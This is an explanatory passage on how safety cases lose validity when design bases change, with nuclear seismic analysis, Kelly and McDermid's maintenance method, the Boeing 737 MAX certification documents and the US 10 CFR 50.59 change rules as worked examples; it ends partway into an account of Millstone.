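# How safety cases lose validity after late design-basis changes, and how independent verification detects it

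## Safety cases, design bases and the terms of nuclear licensing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since followed. For a nuclear plant, the argument fills many documents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, uses the term for all the documentation with which a designer or operator demonstrates safety in its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). This documentation takes years to write, and the plant, the knowledge of its site and the rules can change in the meantime. ONR therefore expects operators to treat the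 case as a set of living documents and keep it consistent with the plant.

### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is the facts offered to support it, and the argument is the reasoning that shows why those facts are enough. An argument may also depend on assumptions, which are taken as given, and on a context, which is the equipment, operating conditions and period it covers. ONR expects a safety case to state both.

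One example is a pump that must keep running after an earthquake so that water continues to carry heat away from the reactor core. Its safety case might look like this, with invented figures and shaking measured in g (the acceleration due to gravity).

| Part | The pump's case |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | After the specified earthquake, the pump still delivers enough cooling water. |
| Argument | An identical pump kept running on a test rig that shook it harder than the earthquake will shake this one. |
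| Evidence | A test report, with shaking up to 1.8 g; a calculation that puts the peak shaking at the pump's floor at 1.2 g; an inspection record for the anchor bolts. |
| Assumption | The calculation started from the earthquake that the plant currently has to withstand. |
| Context | This pump, on this floor, in every normal operating state of the reactor. |

The test report will be as accurate in thirty years as it is today. But whether 1.8 g is enough depends on the 1.2 g it is compared with, which in turn depends on an earthquake specified in a different document, possibly by a different company.

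Real cases stack such arguments. The claim about the pump would support a larger claim that the plant can cool its core after an earthquake, which would in turn support a claim about the whole plant. An important claim usually needs several "legs", as ONR calls them, with different types of evidence, so the pump might have a stress calculation and a record of similar pumps in service as well as its test. The documents follow the same order, with the main claims in summary reports at the top and the calculations and test results in the lowest tier. This layout lets a plant manager read the case, but it also puts the 1.2 g several documents away from the sentence that relies on it.

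### Design basis and licensing basis

The earthquake in the pump's safety case is part of the plant's design basis, which consists of the conditions the plant must be designed to withstand and the functions and limits that follow from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary defines the term as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account so that the plant can withstand them without exceeding its authorised limits. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* focuses on equipment. It defines design bases as information that identifies the specific functions a structure, system or component must perform and the specific values, or ranges of values, that bound its design. Some of those values come from accepted engineering practice and others from analysis of a postulated accident. For the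 pump, the function is to deliver a flow of water, and one of the values is the level of shaking during which it must maintain that flow.

A design basis is the chosen range of conditions that a plant is designed to withstand. More severe events are possible, and regulators expect some provision for them, but the detailed commitments about how each pump and pipe will perform cover only conditions within the design basis. Changing the design basis after the design is finished therefore affects every item whose figures came from it.

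The licensing basis is wider than the design basis and consists of the requirements, commitments and analyses on which a regulator's permission rests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 54.3 Definitions* defines the American version, the "current licensing basis", for the purpose of licence renewal. It includes the regulations, orders, licence conditions and exemptions that apply to a particular plant, the design-basis information in its latest safety analysis report, and the operator's written commitments that are still in effect. Those commitments may appear in a reply to a regulator's bulletin or in a report on an incident. For example, if the operator promised in a letter to the regulator to inspect the pump's anchor bolts every two years, that letter is part of the licensing basis. The strength that the bolts must have is part of the design basis, and therefore also part of the licensing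 basis.

The same section singles out analyses that contain a time limit, such as a calculation that assumes 40 years of operation. Those assumptions have a known end date, but the assumption about the pump's earthquake has no fixed end date because it holds only until someone revises the design-basis earthquake.

### The British and the American approach

Nobody in Britain may install or operate a reactor without a site licence, and ONR attaches conditions to the licence. Condition 23 obliges the licensee to "produce an adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, explains how inspectors judge adequacy. The underlying duty comes from general workplace law, which requires employers to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable but lets the licensee decide how to do so. ONR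 does not prescribe the format of the case, and most of its principles are guidance, so a licensee may depart from them if it can show an equivalent result.

The licensee also owns the case, whoever drafts it. In *Safety cases*, a newer guide, ONR expects the owner to understand the case's assumptions and to have the technical ability to act on contractors' work. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a company can obtain its licence before it has a pre-construction safety report, but it needs that report to justify starting safety-related construction, typically the first structural concrete. Early versions of a case consist largely of intentions and claims, and the evidence follows as the design matures.

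In the United States, the central document is the safety analysis report, which the applicant files with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 52.79 Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* requires it to describe the facility, present the design bases and the limits on operation, and analyse the plant's safety. Applicants who take the traditional two-step route file a preliminary version for the construction permit and a final version for the operating licence. NRC staff then judge the report against the Commission's rules. One rule requires equipment important to safety to withstand earthquakes without losing its ability to perform its safety functions. NRC's *Development of Floor Design Response Spectra for Seismic Design of Floor-Supported Equipment* (1978) starts from this rule.

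The British and American systems overlap. British inspectors have numerical risk targets and engineering principles, and American safety analysis reports contain plenty of argument. American regulatory guides, such as the 1978 one, aren't binding. They describe methods that the NRC staff accept, and an applicant may propose others. The systems differ mainly in what the regulator measures a submission against. If a licensee's earthquake figure goes out of date, a British licensee's safety argument is no longer fully supported, while an American licensee has departed from a rule or from something it told the regulator in writing. Either can happen without anyone at the plant knowing. Both systems also have tests for deciding which changes need new analysis or approval.

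The American rules are changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite most of its reactor licensing framework, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported, and its chairman hoped to bring a final version before the Commission around the turn of the year. A narrower rule, which became final in October 2026, lets companies reuse test data from government demonstration reactors in a commercial application if they identify how the two plants differ in design, site or hazards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. In safety-case terms, this condition concerns context, because evidence from one plant supports a claim about another only as far as the two match.

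### From an earthquake to a force on a pipe

To choose the brackets for a pipe, an engineer needs a specific force, not just the requirement to "withstand the earthquake". Arriving at that force takes four steps.

The first is the ground motion at the site, which specialists often specify as a record of acceleration against time. American practice at the time of the 1978 guide used two earthquakes. Safety-related equipment had to still function after the first, a severe one, and the second applied to the equipment needed for continued operation.

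Next, analysts model the building mathematically, in effect as a set of masses joined by springs, and apply the ground motion to its base to calculate how each floor moves. A floor can shake much harder than the ground because a building amplifies motion close to its natural frequencies, the rates at which it sways when disturbed.

The third step turns the motion of a floor into a response spectrum, a curve showing how strongly equipment of each natural frequency would shake at that place during the specified earthquake. Picture a row of weights on springs, all fixed to the floor and each tuned to a different frequency. For one of them, with natural frequency f, the displacement x relative to the floor obeys

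x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = −a(t)

where a(t) is the acceleration of the floor, ω is 2πf, and ζ measures how quickly the spring's motion dies away. The analyst solves this for the whole earthquake, notes the largest total acceleration of the weight, and plots it against f. Repeating the calculation for all the other frequencies gives the curve. If a(t) is the motion of the ground, the result is a ground response spectrum. If it is the motion of a floor, engineers call it a floor response spectrum.

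The curve has sharp peaks at the building's natural frequencies, and nobody knows those frequencies exactly, since the stiffness of the soil and the concrete is uncertain. NRC staff therefore want each peak widened. Their formula for the amount on either side is

Δf = √[(0.05f)² + (Δf₁)² + (Δf₂)² + …]

where f is now the building frequency at the peak, and each numbered term is the shift that one uncertain property could cause. Take a peak at 5 hertz, with 0.4 hertz of uncertainty from the soil and 0.3 from the concrete. Then Δf comes to about 0.56 hertz, and the peak stretches from roughly 4.4 to 5.6. The result may not fall below a tenth of f, and an analyst who skips the calculation must use 0.15f. The method is old. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* notes that its criteria rest on techniques from before 1978 and that an update could treat the uncertainties better.

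The equipment comes last. Vasilyev explains in *Development of Floor Design Response Spectra. Rules and Practice* that the floor response spectrum usually represents the earthquake in the design of piping and equipment that stand on a floor. The piping engineer calculates the natural frequency of a stretch of pipe on its supports and reads the acceleration at that frequency off the spectrum. If the pipe weighs 200 kilograms and sways at 5 hertz, and the spectrum gives 1.2 g there, the sideways force is about 2,400 newtons. (Real piping sways in several ways at once, and the engineer combines them.) The brackets have to hold that force together with the other loads on the pipe. For the pump, the engineer compares two curves, because the test rig has to shake harder than the floor at every frequency that matters. The single pair of figures in the table was a simplification of this comparison.

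Analysts split the work because a model of the complete plant would be unmanageable. Only heavy systems that affect how the building moves, such as the reactor coolant system, may need to be included in the building model. For nearly everything else, one group produces the floor curves and another, sometimes at a different firm, uses them. The second group's calculations can be correct but still be based on an outdated curve or one for the wrong floor.

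### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that people did the work correctly against its specification, while validation means checking that the specification was right for the purpose. A reviewer who recalculates the force on the pipe from the same floor curve and gets 2,400 newtons again has verified the calculation. To validate it, someone has to check whether the curve describes how that floor would actually respond and whether the specified earthquake suits the site.

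Official usage separates verification from validation less clearly. The IAEA glossary describes verification as determining whether a product's quality or performance is as stated, intended or required, and validation as determining whether it is adequate for its intended function. These definitions broadly fit the distinction, but a note to the second ties validation to checking against the specification of requirements, which sounds more like verification, and adds that validation may involve more judgement. The glossary's distinction is clearer for computer models. Verifying a model means confirming that the program correctly implements the intended equations, and validating it means comparing its predictions with observations of the real system.

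Engineers have few observations against which to validate a seismic design, because most plants never experience the earthquake in their design basis. They can test a pump on a rig, but not how the site would respond to that earthquake. Much of the validation therefore depends on expert judgement about the ground, which new data may overturn after the plant is built. Verification won't detect that change, because a recalculation from a superseded floor response spectrum will give the same result as the original.

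### What a safety case for an AI system claims

Developers of the most capable AI models have borrowed the term "safety case". Most of this work relies on two definitions, both quoted by Feakins and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it in a particular setting, and Buhl and colleagues define it as an argument that the system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. The main claim therefore concerns one system and one deployment. It is supported by narrower claims, such as that the model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks, or that safeguards would contain it if it misbehaved. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the tradition of safety engineering, object that these arguments rely too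 heavily on tests around the time of release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development.

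## How a revised specification can invalidate a safety case without anyone noticing

A safety case decays when it loses support because the system, its requirements or its use changed and the argument did not. A single claim has decayed if it meets three conditions:

1. The case adequately supported the claim under the specification in force at the time.
2. Something on which that support depended has since changed.
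3. Nobody has revised the argument and evidence to match, or shown that the change makes no difference.

The last condition allows for harmless changes. If an engineer studies a new design-basis earthquake and records a sound reason why it can't affect the pump, the claim about the pump is still supported, even though no figure in its file has changed.

Several other problems can be mistaken for decay. If an engineer enters the wrong weight for a pipe in the original calculation, the claim never had the support it seemed to have. Cases with vague claims or a test report for a different model of pump also lacked support from the start. Physical ageing, such as the corrosion of anchor bolts, happens in the plant, whereas decay happens in the argument and can affect a pump that is still in its crate. Ageing leads to decay only if the bolts corrode faster than the case allowed for and nobody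 revises the case.

The boundary between decay and original error depends on the specification. Suppose geologists discover an old fault near a plant, and the operator adopts a stronger design-basis earthquake. Although the previous earthquake was in one sense always too weak, the engineers who used it calculated correctly under the specification they had. A calculation that still uses the previous earthquake after the revision contains a superseded assumption, and the claim that rests on it has decayed. If an engineer had misread the previous specification, that would be an original error. The difference matters when searching for faults, because an original error can be anywhere in the case, while decay occurs only in parts that depend on a change with a date and usually a document number.

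### The safety case as a network

A safety case can be drawn as a network, with arrows from each premise, calculation, test and claim to whatever relies on it. For the pump, the arrows run from the earthquake through the floor response spectrum to the claims that the pump will keep running and that the plant can cool its core. When someone revises a premise, everything downstream of it needs checking. Most of these checks will be short, because many changes are harmless.

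A safety case can lose validity when nobody checks an analysis that depends on the revised specification. Sometimes the dependence was never recorded. An engineer copied the figure of 1.2 g into a spreadsheet years ago without noting its source, so a search for the floor spectrum's document number won't find the spreadsheet. In other cases the dependence is recorded but someone ignores it, either by oversight or because they judge, without analysis, that the change is too small to matter. A better index would find the spreadsheet, but it wouldn't stop someone from wrongly dismissing a change.

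In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on published work and discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. They found that many safety cases left their assumptions implicit, that long passages of text obscured the dependencies, and that a seemingly innocuous change could significantly affect the argument. Standards required operators to keep their cases up to date but offered little advice on how. The source of a change can also be far from the claim it undermines. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) point out that a change in a system's design, operation or surroundings can invalidate evidence, and that its impact may not be obvious.

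### Two supports and a stronger earthquake

In another example with invented figures, two steel pipe supports can each carry 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The plant's operator adopts a new design-basis earthquake that multiplies the load on each support by 1.6.

| | Support A | Support B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | 100 kN | 100 kN |
| Calculated load, old earthquake | 70 kN | 55 kN |
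| Load under the new earthquake | 112 kN | 88 kN |
| Claim that the support can carry its load | False | True |
| Earthquake used in the calculation on file | Old | Old |

(A real revision is less tidy. It usually changes the shape of the spectrum as well as its height, so the multiplier differs from one item to the next, and the part of the load that comes from the pipe's own weight stays the same.)

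The safety claim for Support A is no longer valid, because the earthquake that the plant now has to withstand could break the support. Support B is strong enough to withstand that earthquake, but its safety claim has also lost validity, because the only calculation behind it uses the earthquake from the old specification.

Nobody can tell the two supports apart until someone multiplies by 1.6, because both files contain a correct calculation and a comfortable margin. If only false claims counted as decay, the operator would have to redo the analysis to find out whether the case had decayed, but would have no grounds for redoing it. Permission to operate also depends on reasons the operator can show a regulator, and the operator currently has none for Support B.

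A claim that is still true but rests on an outdated calculation can also cause trouble. Suppose that, two years later, a designer wants to hang another pipe from Support B, which would add 15 kN under the new earthquake. The designer adds this to the 55 kN in the calculation on file, gets 70 kN and approves the pipe. The actual total is 103 kN, so the support is now overloaded even though each step looked reasonable.

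The remedy depends on how the safety case became invalid. Support A needs more steel or a lighter load, while Support B needs a new calculation, which may take an afternoon.

### How likely a stale document is

A large plant has far more than two supports. Suppose that 200 documents depend on the old earthquake and that each has a 0.98 probability of receiving a correct update. If the updates succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one document is stale is

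1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

On average, four of the 200 documents will be stale. The success rate of 0.98 is an assumption, but a somewhat higher rate wouldn't change the result much. The chance of having any stale documents falls below 5% only if fewer than about one in 3,900 updates fails.

Most stale documents will be like the file for Support B, whose conclusion happens to remain true. But if staff update 98% of documents correctly and one in ten of the stale ones contains a false claim, the chance that the case contains at least one such claim is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%, which is still high.

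Independence is a strong assumption, because updates tend to fail together. If ten teams hold 20 documents each, and each team has a 2% chance of never hearing of the new spectrum but otherwise updates everything, the average number of stale documents is still four. The chance of having any falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but in those cases at least 20 documents are stale. If all 200 documents depended on a single distribution list, there would be a 2% chance that all of them were stale. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that any documents are stale but increases the number when some are, which matters to anyone looking for them by sampling or tracing.

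Errors can also arise when information is handed over from one analysis to the next. If a revised earthquake specification has to pass through four handovers to reach a pipe calculation, and each succeeds with probability 0.98, the calculation will use the right load only about 92% of the time, however careful the engineer is. Errors also entered the seismic redesign of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, at a handover between organisations.

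### Kelly and McDermid's maintenance method

Kelly and McDermid propose drawing the network of claims and evidence and using it to follow each change. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which lines connect each claim, or "goal", to the narrower claims and evidence that support it. Assumptions and other context appear beside the claims they apply to. The first three of the method's five steps assess the damage to the safety case, and the last two repair it.

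The main example is a computer-based system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and has to respond in under 5 seconds. Two kinds of evidence support the claim that it does. An analysis of the program's code gave a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the safety argument is accepted, someone discovers a flaw in the software tool used for the analysis.

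1. **Recognise the challenge.** Here someone has to realise that the flaw in the tool matters to the safety case. This can be difficult when nothing in the design has changed. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in a train cab that sounds more often than it needs to, so that drivers learn to cancel it by reflex. An argument that relies on drivers heeding the buzzer has then lost one of its premises, although the equipment works exactly as before.

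2. **Mark the affected element.** The engineer finds the place in the diagram where the problem enters and puts a cross on it. In the reactor example, the cross goes on the results of the timing analysis.

3. **Trace the impact.** The engineer follows the lines from the cross. A challenge to a claim or a piece of evidence calls into question whatever it supports, whatever supports it, and its relation to its context. A challenge to context spreads further, because context that applies to a claim also applies to every narrower claim below it. A new design-basis earthquake is usually context for a claim near the top, so under this rule it affects nearly everything underneath. The rules are deliberately pessimistic and identify only potential damage, leaving the engineer to decide which of it is real.

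4. **Choose a repair.** The options are to relax the requirement, to narrow the context (by restricting how the system may operate, for instance) or to find new evidence. The test result of 2.4 seconds still supports the 5-second limit, so the operator could postpone the repair and accept a weaker argument in the meantime. Rerunning the analysis with a corrected tool is probably better. A repair can do damage of its own, so it goes through the same tracing as the original problem. The rerun, for example, must preserve the assumption that the processor's instruction times are correct.

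5. **Restore the argument from the top down.** The engineer starts at the highest damaged claim and works down to the evidence. If the corrected analysis gave 2.9 seconds, the 2.7-second claim would need rewording, while the 5-second claim could stand.

The flawed tool is an original error by the definition used here, since the analysis was wrong from the start. The method treats it like decay because the damage spreads through the same paths.

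Kelly and McDermid also recommend recording each decision that a change has no impact, together with the reason. Without this record, a later reader can't tell whether someone checked an unchanged document or nobody opened it.

They suggest two ways to build arguments that withstand change. One is a safety margin, which they compare to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs a change before it reaches the claims above. Support A's capacity is 1.43 times its old load and Support B's is 1.82 times, so if both loads rise to 1.6 times their old values, only Support A's capacity is exceeded. But an engineer learns this only by comparing the new loads with the capacities. The other is diverse evidence, such as the combination of analysis and testing in the reactor example. This works only if the change affects one type of evidence and not the other. If a stress calculation and a rig test both assess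 the pump against the same floor spectrum, a new design earthquake undermines both.

Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that the diagram is useful only as far as it matches the documents it represents, and that it leaves out many links between pieces of evidence. For example, a study of how components fail may supply the probabilities in a fault tree, which is a diagram of the ways a larger failure could come about. The engineer has to work through that link before turning to the argument. This gap is serious in seismic design, because the route from ground motion to pipe load consists almost entirely of such links. A diagram of the argument alone would show only the last part of that route. Kelly and McDermid say that links between pieces of evidence need a separate model.

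Their paper works through an example but doesn't report a trial showing that the method finds more stale claims than ordinary practice. They also consider software support vital for all but trivial cases. Later researchers have proposed more automated methods, but *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic literature review, reports that companies still do this work by hand and that the process is expensive and prone to error. The review also found that existing methods flag more elements than a change affects. Engineers who have dismissed many harmless flags may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

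Jaradat, Punnekkat and Bate also note that changes often come years after a system enters service, when it is harder to know which parts of the argument they affect. They propose preparing for changes in advance with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when one of its inputs does. For the supports, this could be as simple as writing "valid up to 1.43 times the present load" on Support A's calculation. Anyone who received the new design-basis earthquake would then see at once that the calculation no longer held.

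### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of the definition because official inquiries compared its safety documents with successive versions of its software. Aircraft makers don't submit a safety case in the British nuclear sense, but their safety assessments have the same parts: claims about hazards, and supporting analyses that rest on assumptions about the design and the crew.

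The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate it. Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016, it decided to revise the software to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft a year later.

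The change let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, rather than 0.6. Indonesia's final accident report, quoted in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019), found that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor set off MCAS on two flights soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

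#### Which assessments Boeing revised

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, gives the most detailed account of the documents. The reviewers traced the MCAS requirements through successive revisions. Boeing based its analysis of single and multiple failures on Revision C, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the system safety assessment stayed at Revision C. The reviewers saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any later version of the software. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment didn't describe the extension to low speed either.

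Boeing knew that extending MCAS to low speeds could affect the safety assessment, and it considered updating the assessment. It decided against a revision because it judged high speed to be the critical condition for MCAS.

Boeing did reconsider the hazard when it extended MCAS. The NTSB reports that after the March 2016 change, pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a motion simulator. Unintended MCAS activation was still classified as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

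Accounts differ on how thorough the simulator work was. Boeing told the NTSB that its tests included MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as it could. Indonesian investigators, in the account given by AirlineRatings, found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or looked at repeated activations. The more serious flaw, on either account, was that Boeing's engineers made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, the same false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude, but the pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions.

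#### Decay and older weaknesses

The definition separates several problems that accounts of the MAX often run together.

| Part of the safety argument | After the extension to low speed | Type of problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System safety assessment | Stayed at Revision C | Decay |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Did not describe the extension | Decay |
| Hazard classification | Pilots re-evaluated it and kept it at "major" | Flawed test |
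| Expected crew response to a false angle-of-attack reading | Carried over from earlier aircraft | Decay, starting with the introduction of MCAS |
| Assumed reaction time of about four seconds | Unchanged | Weak from the start |

The assumption about crew response in the fourth row came from earlier Boeing programmes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that MCAS had invalidated this assumption under certain conditions, because a false reading could now move the stabiliser as well as trigger alerts. Boeing reused the assumption without formally validating it for the new aircraft. The assumption began to lose validity when Boeing added MCAS, before it extended the software to low speed.

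FAA guidance was for test pilots to wait before responding to a simulated fault, often allowing one second to recognise it and three more to react. Manufacturers seem to have treated these four seconds as the time an ordinary airline pilot would need. The reviewers found no studies to support the figure, and research on airline pilots had measured much longer reaction times. The three-second reaction allowance dates back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly, so it may have had better support then.

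Raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the weak assumption about pilot reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would reach the 0.6-degree limit in just over two seconds, before the pilot was expected to react, but would take about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees. A pilot who responded after four seconds would stop it at about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected to be manageable, while a slower pilot could face more than twice as much. The flight recorders of the two aircraft that crashed show that the first activations lasted ten and nine seconds.

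Boeing also concluded that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one, because it assumed the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the final few activations.

#### Why so few people saw the problem

Boeing's engineers recorded many of their assumptions in internal "coordination sheets", separately from the system's requirements database. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no obvious mechanism for checking that these assumptions remained valid as the design developed. Many of the certification documents were revisions of 737 NG documents, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, the links existed, but nobody had recorded them in one place.

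Knowledge of the change was just as uneven at the FAA. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. The inspector general's later report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS.

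Boeing argued that MCAS was not new because the Air Force's 767 tanker already had a version of it. But HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reported that the tanker's version compared the readings of two sensors. The MAX's version relied on one, so the tanker's record could not show how the MAX would respond to a single faulty sensor.

An up-to-date safety assessment might not have prevented the accidents. When pilots re-evaluated the hazard, they used a test that left out the other alerts and again classified it as "major". A new assessment built on the same assumptions about the crew could easily have reached the same result. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, however, believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to design changes that improved safety.

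## The rules that decide when a change reopens the safety analysis

Nuclear operators replace pumps, rewrite procedures and redo calculations all the time, and no regulator could approve every such change in advance. Licensing systems therefore let operators make most changes on their own authority and require them to take the rest to the regulator first. Operators use a procedure called change control to separate the two kinds of change and to update every document that a change affects. In the United States, section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations determines which changes must go to the regulator first. (Its usual citation is 10 CFR 50.59, because the NRC's rules fill part of Title 10 in the Code of Federal Regulations.) British licensees write their own procedures under their site licences and also review the whole safety case about every ten years.

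### What counts as a change

The American rule dates from 1962. A licensee may alter its plant or procedures without asking the NRC unless the alteration affects the technical specifications (operating limits attached to the licence) or meets one of eight criteria. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, a method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it.

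Engineers call the first check against this definition "screening". A part can count even if the safety analysis report never mentions it. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that set out the present version of the rule, gives the example of a pump's bearings. The report may not mention the bearings, but it describes what the pump has to do, so an engineer who wants different bearings must check whether they affect the pump's performance. Taking a component out of service for maintenance doesn't normally count, but leaving it out for long enough has the same effect as removing it.

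The word "evaluation" is the important part of the definition for the decay of safety cases. If licensees could revise their calculations freely, one might adopt a more favourable analysis, put the result in its safety analysis report, and later install a weaker pump on the grounds that it still satisfied the report. The NRC ruled this out by treating the revised analysis as a change in its own right.

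Changes that the regulator demands go through the same process. For example, an NRC rule requires plants to cope with a station blackout, which is a loss of alternating-current power. A licensee might comply by connecting a new diesel generator to the circuits that supply its safety equipment, but it would first have to evaluate whether the connection made those circuits more likely to fail. New knowledge fits the definition of a change less easily, because a geologist can find a fault without anyone modifying the plant. This later led to a dispute over the Shoreline fault near Diablo Canyon.

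### The eight criteria applied to a new pump

Suppose the operator wants to replace the cooling pump with a newer model that takes four seconds longer to reach full flow. After an accident, water would reach the core later, and the calculated thyroid dose to someone at the site boundary would rise from 25 to 40 rem (an older unit of radiation dose). The regulatory limit is 300 rem. The other figures in this example are invented.

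| The licensee needs approval if the change would: | The new pump |
| --- | --- |
| (i) more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed | No. The pump responds to accidents and does not start them. |
| (ii) more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions | No. The pump and its anchor bolts stay within their stress limits in the design-basis earthquake. |
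| (iii) more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident already analysed | No. The dose rises by 15 rem, and the allowance is 27.5 rem. |
| (iv) more than minimally increase the consequences of a malfunction already analysed | No. If the pump fails to start, the dose is the same as before. |
| (v) create the possibility of a different type of accident | No. |
| (vi) create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | No. Like the old pump, it can stop or deliver too little water. |
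| (vii) take the plant beyond a design-basis limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, or alter that limit | No. Peak pressure in the containment building rises from 3.2 to 3.4 bar, and the limit is 4.0. |
| (viii) depart from a method of evaluation described in the safety analysis report | No. The engineers used the same method as before. |

The allowance in the third row is a tenth of the gap between the present calculated dose, D, and the limit, L:

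allowance = 0.1 × (L − D) = 0.1 × (300 − 25) = 27.5 rem

For some accidents, the NRC's review plan also sets a lower guideline that the new total must not exceed. The example assumes no such guideline applies.

The operator can therefore install the pump without approval, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining why approval was not needed. It must also report a summary of such changes at least every 24 months, according to NRC inspection guidance (2001).

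Small differences in the design or the analysis would reverse the answer. If the new pump shared a digital controller with its backup, one software fault could stop both, and the safety analysis report may not cover that result. If the 40 rem came from a new computer model, the operator would generally need approval however small the increase, unless the NRC had already approved the model for that use.

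The answer in the second row also depends on which earthquake the engineers assumed. If they took the pump's shaking from a superseded floor response spectrum, their "no" is unsupported, and none of the other criteria would expose the mistake. The licensee compares each change with the safety analysis report, so an outdated figure in the report becomes the standard for judging the change.

### A threshold for approval, not a test of safety

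Thompson (1997), then the acting head of the NRC's staff, told the agency's commissioners in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* that section 50.59 is "a regulatory threshold" and not a test of whether a change is safe.

Two of the NRC's examples concern a fuel-handling accident with a dose limit of 300 rem and a guideline of 75 rem. At one plant, a modification raises the calculated dose from 50 to 70 rem. The licensee may proceed without approval because the increase of 20 rem is within its allowance of 25. At the other plant, the dose rises from 25 to 65 rem. That licensee needs approval because the increase of 40 rem exceeds its allowance of 27.5, even though the resulting dose is lower than at the first plant.

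The criteria measure how far a change moves a plant from the analysis that the NRC accepted when it gave permission, rather than how safe the change is. The increase allowed without approval also shrinks as the calculated value nears the limit. For example, if the calculated dose to control-room staff is 4 rem and the limit is 5 rem, the licensee may add only 0.1 rem without approval.

The older version of the rule called a change that crossed the threshold an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped the phrase in 1999 because it encouraged people to confuse the need for approval with a finding about safety. Even when a change needs no approval, the licensee must still meet every other regulation.

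### Keeping the safety analysis report current

Because every criterion depends on the safety analysis report, a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.71(e), requires licensees to update it so that it "contains the latest information developed" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The NRC intended this rule to give each plant a single, complete document that could serve as the baseline for future changes. Licensees must also account for changes they have made since the last update, so that they compare each new change with the plant's current state.

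Neither the industry nor the NRC applied the updating rule properly. Thompson reported that they had not made sure that the safety analysis reports included the effects of all new analyses. When a licensee modified its plant to meet a new requirement, the new design basis might appear only in its correspondence with the NRC. The safety analysis report, which engineers used as their baseline, would then still contain the superseded assumptions that the rule was meant to prevent. An engineer who later checked a change against the report wouldn't find the new design basis, and could alter the equipment without a 50.59 evaluation.

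### Millstone and the design inspections

In 1995 the NRC recognised that Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had refuelled in a way that its safety analysis report did not cover. Spent fuel keeps producing heat after it leaves the reactor, so the analysis of a storage pool has to assume how much fuel will arrive and how soon after shutdown. If operators move more fuel than assumed, or move it earlier, the calculation no longer matches the heat that the pool's cooling system has to remove.

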